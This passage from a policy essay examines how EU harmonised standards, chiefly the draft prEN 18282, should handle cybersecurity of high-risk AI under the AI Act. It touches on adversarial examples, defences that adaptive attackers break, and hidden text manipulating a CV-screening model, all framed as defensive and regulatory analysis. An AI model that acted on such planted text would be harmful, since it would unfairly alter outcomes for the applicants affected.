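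Cropping an image changes far more than 8/255 per colour value, so a RobustBench score doesn't measure protection against cropping. Scores carry over poorly even between kinds of small change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different ways of limiting the change. A provider that quoted only the best score could badly mislead buyers about its model's robustness.

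The objection is right about the benchmark but barely weakens the JRC's argument. If an attacker can crop an image as well as make small changes to it, the model's robust accuracy can't be higher than with small changes alone, so a model that fails the narrow test will also fail the wider one. The objection does show that a provider needs to know which changes its own attackers can make. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which drew on information from practitioners about their AI systems, found that all six of the attacks it studied were possible in practice, but that only a small percentage of the reported settings were vulnerable.

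### Whether accepted practice is too low a bar

In its slides of April 2025, the AI Office tells providers of high-risk systems to "comply with state-of-the-art cybersecurity practice". Most people take "state of the art" to mean the best available. If it means only what engineers generally accept, a provider could ignore a better defence until its competitors had adopted it.

The 2023 study of practitioners found that security was not a main influence on how they set up their systems, and concluded that making those systems more secure would take regulation. If standard-setters wait for accepted practice, and companies wait for the standards before changing what they do, accepted practice may take a long time to improve.

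The record of new defences is still a good reason for caution. If a standard had adopted some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, based on the near-zero attack success rates originally reported, providers could have claimed a presumption of conformity for measures that an adaptive attacker beats nine times out of ten. It seems better to wait until independent researchers have tried to break a defence. A few months of serious attempts would provide more evidence of its robustness than years of use without them.

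A provider can follow a standard and add a newer defence without losing the presumption of conformity for what the standard covers. The extra burden of proof arises when the provider replaces one of the standard's measures with a new one, or relies on a new one where the standard has none.

Providers must meet a minimum based on risk as well as follow accepted practice. A recital of the Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a level of cybersecurity "appropriate to the risks", and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Without this minimum, the last step of the JRC's argument would make no sense, because a provider could always reply that nobody else can secure the model either, and a technology with no working defences would comply automatically.

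### When nothing fills the gap

Measures outside the model make up for its weaknesses best if they don't have to recognise an attack. A detector for adversarial examples sits outside the model, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Attackers can also fool detectors built on language models. It is safer to assume that the model will produce a harmful output and to limit what happens next, for example by not letting a model that reads untrusted text take actions.

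Limits on queries can help too, because an attacker who sees only a model's answers often needs hundreds of attempts to find an adversarial example. But they don't stop an attacker who develops the example on a similar model and then submits it once.

A public agency might use a language model to read documents uploaded by benefit applicants, decide who is eligible and pay at once. Strangers would control the input, and no official would look at the result. The agency could require an official to approve each payment, or cap the amounts. If it insists on immediate and uncapped payments, it may have no way of making the risk acceptable. The Joint Research Centre links possible non-compliance to "emerging AI technologies", but this example shows that how an organisation uses a technology matters as much as how mature it is.

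The JRC does not say who decides that a system has reached this point. Under the Act, the provider usually makes the first judgement, because it assesses its own system for most uses in Annex III. This is a weak safeguard because a company that has spent years on a product has strong reasons to believe one more filter will be enough, and its own tests can easily support that belief, as the near-zero figures for the 12 defences did. National authorities can step in later, but by then the system is already in use.

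An outside assessor would have less of a stake in the result, but not necessarily better methods. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many AI-specific risks, including the poisoning of training data, do not fit existing audit procedures. An assessor could at least ask who tried to break the system, whether they knew how its defences worked, and how many attempts they had. If the only evidence comes from testing against a fixed list of old attacks, the provider hasn't shown that the system can withstand an attacker who adapts.

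## What a standard can settle in advance

An assessor who asks how many attempts the testers had also needs to know how many are enough. A harmonised standard could set a number, or at least a method for calculating one. But JTC 21 has to write one text for CV-ranking tools, hospital software and high-risk systems that nobody has built yet, which limits how specific it can be.

A standard can take three approaches, shown here for the CV tool:

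- **Prescribe a defence.** The provider must put the applicant's text in a fenced-off section. An assessor can check this in minutes, but the standard is out of date as soon as someone breaks the defence.
- **Prescribe a procedure.** The provider must work out who could manipulate a CV and how, choose measures and document the choice. This suits any system, but a provider can complete every step and still sell an insecure tool.
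- **Set an outcome and a test.** Hidden text may change the shortlist in no more than a certain share of attempts by testers who know the defences. The provider can choose any defence that passes, but someone has to pick the share, and the testers have to be good.

The JRC wants a procedure and tested outcomes together. Calling its approach "process-oriented" leaves out half of it.

### Why the existing standards were not enough

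In their May 2023 analysis, Soler Garrido and colleagues noted that JTC 21 already planned European standards to address many of the gaps in the international ones. They also pointed to other existing standards for areas that needed more attention.

The obvious starting point for cybersecurity was the ISO/IEC 27000 series, the international standards for managing information security. In its 2024 policy brief, the Joint Research Centre accepts that some of the series' controls apply to AI, mainly to the infrastructure a system runs on. Attacks such as poisoning and evasion need separate coverage.

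The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had published a similar assessment, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, in March 2023, with comments from the JRC. In it, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) point out that ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard in the series, applies to an organisation as a whole. The right security measures, however, depend on the particular system. A recruitment company could hold a 27001 certificate and still sell a tool that hidden text manipulates every time.

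A more specific standard, ISO/IEC 27090, was only at the preparatory stage then. ISO/IEC published it on 14 October 2026 as *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). It describes threats specific to AI and ways to detect and mitigate them. But ISO's abstract, which ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* page reproduces, describes the content as guidance, and according to the JRC, a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. Providers can still use the standard as a catalogue of threats for their risk assessment.

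The JRC also objects that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If someone manipulates a recruitment company's CV tool, the company may lose a client and a qualified applicant may lose a job. A company that looks only at its own risks could reasonably ignore a few manipulated shortlists, because its clients would probably never notice.

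The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

### Procedure and tested outcomes in the 2024 brief

New threats and countermeasures keep appearing, so the JRC wants the standard mainly to require a security risk assessment and a mitigation plan. The standard can also define specific security objectives and how providers should test whether they meet them. The JRC expects these objectives to apply mainly to the system, especially where measures for the model or the training data can't be expected to work perfectly.

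For the CV tool, an objective might be that hidden text does not change who gets on the shortlist. The provider would test the complete tool, and either the text extraction or the model could stop the attack.

The JRC takes much the same approach to accuracy, human oversight and robustness. In each case it doubts that a standard can list the right measures or metrics for every system, and asks for clear rules on choosing and testing them. Its approach to cybersecurity is therefore not an exception made because current defences are weak.

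### Prescriptive about the test, open about the defence

The JRC also wants standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", with requirements that an assessor can verify. It warns against too many requirements, especially abstract ones. This seems hard to reconcile with its view that nobody can mandate concrete security measures in advance for every system.

The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards makes the problem harder. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A clause that only tells providers to assess their risks and choose suitable measures would have trouble passing. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, including JRC staff, used this checklist to review all the draft standards for the Act. The level of detail in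 the technical requirements was one of the main problems they found.

One way out is to prescribe how the provider gets from a risk to a pass mark. Suppose a standard required every provider to state how often attacks may change an outcome, turn this into a limit for a single attempt, and show through testing, with 95% confidence, that the system stays within the limit. (The rule and the figures are invented.)

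The provider of the CV tool decides that manipulation may affect at most 2% of shortlists. If each vacancy attracts 20 manipulated CVs and the attempts are independent, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ ≤ 0.02,

which gives a limit of about 0.1%. If every attack in the test fails, the number of attacks n that the provider needs follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

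At that limit, n is 2,966. Now take a closed system, where an attacker has only a 5% chance of getting in and then makes 20 attempts. With the same 2% limit on the overall risk, the condition becomes

0.05 × [1 − (1 − p)²⁰] ≤ 0.02.

Here p can be as high as 2.5%, and 118 failed attacks are enough. The same rule produces very different pass marks for the two systems without specifying any defence, and an assessor can check both calculations. A standard can be prescriptive in this sense even if its drafters don't know which defences will work in five years.

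Under this rule the provider still chose the 2%, and it has an obvious interest in choosing a lenient figure. A standard could require the provider to justify the figure by the harm to applicants, but how many unfair rejections are acceptable is not really a technical question. The statistics hold only for attacks like the ones in the test. Testing nearly 3,000 copies of old attacks would reveal little about how well the system resists an applicant who adapts to the defence, so the standard has to specify what the testers know about the system and how hard they must try to defeat it.

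### The draft standard of May 2026

The draft cybersecurity standard from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026. It supports Article 15(5). Under the draft, the provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and then selects measures and tests them.

| What the JRC asked for in 2024 | Corresponding part of prEN 18282 |
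|---|---|
| A security risk assessment and mitigation plan | Clauses 6 to 10, from circumstances to measures |
| Specific coverage of attacks on AI | Clause 10.3 on evasion, divided into prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control, with similar clauses for the other attacks in Article 15 |
| Security objectives, mainly for the system | Clause 5.3 on required outcomes, within a framework for the AI system |
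| Verification through testing | Clause 11.5 on adversarial testing, including assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and clause 11.9 on acceptance criteria |
| No fixed list of measures for every system | Principle 3, which allows alternatives that the provider can justify |
| Allowance for imperfect defences | Principle 4, which rules out guarantees against all attacks |

The similarity doesn't prove that the JRC influenced the draft. Its staff helped review the drafts in 2025, but the Commission says its representatives take no part in drafting. Anyone who starts from Article 15 and the standardisation request could arrive at a similar structure, and the five headings in clause 10.3 come straight from the Act.

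Acceptance criteria matter most for the JRC's approach, because without them a provider can run a test and declare any result good enough. According to its scope, the draft standard includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But clause 11.9, which covers acceptance criteria, takes up less than a page according to the table of contents. That is enough for a rule on how to set pass marks, but hardly enough for separate pass marks for medical devices, recruitment tools and border control, so most of the choice presumably stays with the provider.

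Principle 3 also lets providers replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, provided they justify it in the technical documentation. This makes sense while defences are immature, and it avoids forcing a hospital to use adversarial training that makes its scan reader less accurate. But a provider that replaces one of the standard's measures could still claim to have followed the standard. If the Commission accepted the text in this form, the provider might keep the presumption of conformity based on its own reasoning.

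This is a loophole if principle 3 lets a provider replace a measure with only a written justification for the alternative, because the standard then falls back to prescribing a procedure. If the alternative has to pass the same adversarial tests as the measure it replaces, the provider gains flexibility without losing security. JTC 21 should state explicitly that the tests still apply to the alternative.

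The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords, and refers providers to other standards and established practice. A provider who fully follows prEN 18282 could still leave the recruitment database open to anyone with a stolen password. This approach avoids rewriting the ISO/IEC 27000 series, but it fits badly with the JRC's view that providers should secure the whole system with both conventional and AI-specific measures. It also means that the presumption of conformity does not cover ordinary weaknesses.

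The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, but the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Separate definitions of model evasion and prompt injection cover most of the remaining inputs, but a provider that relied only on the definition of an adversarial example could still test too narrowly.

The other definition concerns cybersecurity risk. One of its notes, taken from an ISO/IEC 27000 standard, describes the harm as harm to an organisation. This brings back the perspective that the JRC had asked the drafters to move away from, although the draft mentions safety, health and fundamental rights in its introduction and follows the Act in its general definition of risk.

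### Could standards require more now?

The European standards body ETSI adopted its own standard on 8 December 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. An earlier version, which ETSI (2025) described in an April 2025 announcement, broke its 13 principles down into 72 items that a company can track. A companion document explains how to assess conformance.

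EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and does not link it to any directive or regulation. A provider who follows it gets useful evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity.

It is still a good argument for fixing more in advance. Its principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. A standard can require a provider to keep track of where its model came from even while adversarial robustness remains unsolved. The JRC is right that no list of measures will suit every system in full, but a standard can still make some measures compulsory instead of leaving them all to the risk assessment. A short compulsory minimum would stop a provider from using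 its risk assessment to justify skipping basic precautions.

None of ETSI's 13 principles specifies a particular defence inside the model, though, and one of them is to evaluate threats and manage risks. ETSI's example supports requiring more of the practices that already work, but not prescribing adversarial training or a particular filter against prompt injection.

Bezombes and colleagues also think that existing practice covers much of what is needed. They argue that AI is essentially software, so general security standards apply to it if companies get guidance on how to use them. For example, data poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which software quality assurance already addresses to some extent. But they consider much of the work on adversarial examples and robustness too immature to standardise fully. They add that research results are often not comparable, so it isn't always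 clear which defence works under which conditions.

This is close to the JRC's position, with more emphasis on guidance. The disagreement is mostly about legal effect, since guidance can help an engineer without supporting a presumption of conformity. Bezombes and colleagues also found no standards that adequately described the skills needed to audit and test AI systems. That gap is serious for any approach based on testing, because an assessor who can't tell a strong attack from a weak one can't judge a test's result. In its brief, the JRC asks for the standards on conformity assessment to include criteria for assessors' competence.

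The legal scholar Federica Casarosa makes a more fundamental criticism in *The risk of unreliable standards* (2024). She argues that the Act's cybersecurity requirements are too vague, that ENISA has only an advisory role, and that stakeholders have too little say. She also criticises the lack of a timetable for revising standards, given how quickly security practice changes.

Her complaint about participation applies less to the current situation, because it is aimed largely at common specifications, which the Commission can write itself, and the Commission told the Ombudsman it was not planning any. Article 15 is also broader than she suggests. Besides training, it covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which usually happen once a system is in use.

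The criticism of vagueness is harder to answer. The JRC's approach moves the detail from the law to the standard, and then to the provider's risk assessment. If the standard doesn't constrain that assessment, the detail is left to the company that has the most to gain from keeping it vague. She is right about revision too. A standard based on tests should last longer than a list of defences, but its lists of attacks and its assumptions about attackers will also go out of date.

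### Deadlines and who writes the rules

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of already active experts were to finalise the drafts, and that a draft could skip the final vote if the public enquiry, the round of comments and voting by national standards bodies, was positive.

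According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 addresses the enquiry comments only in the next version, which it starts work on immediately after publication. If JTC 21 skips the vote on prEN 18282, an objection to principle 3 or the definition of risk may therefore not affect the first edition. There would still be a second edition, which partly meets Casarosa's concern about revision.

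EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard available so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17. The standard can make a provider's security work more orderly, but it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

The German enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. No overall result appears to be public. The standard's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, less than eleven months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems. The Commission still has to assess the text and cite it in the Official Journal within that time. If the standard comes late, the Commission could issue guidance, but it would not have the same legal effect.

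The people who write these rules work largely out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission did not publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts or ensure a balanced membership. The Ombudsman's office found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, recorded on the case page *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But two days later, the office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wanted the Commission to make the process more transparent.

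Her request matters for cybersecurity because a choice that seems technical, such as how much testers may know about a defence, can decide whether a product passes. The Commission's reply cites a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check who works for a company whose products the standard will cover.
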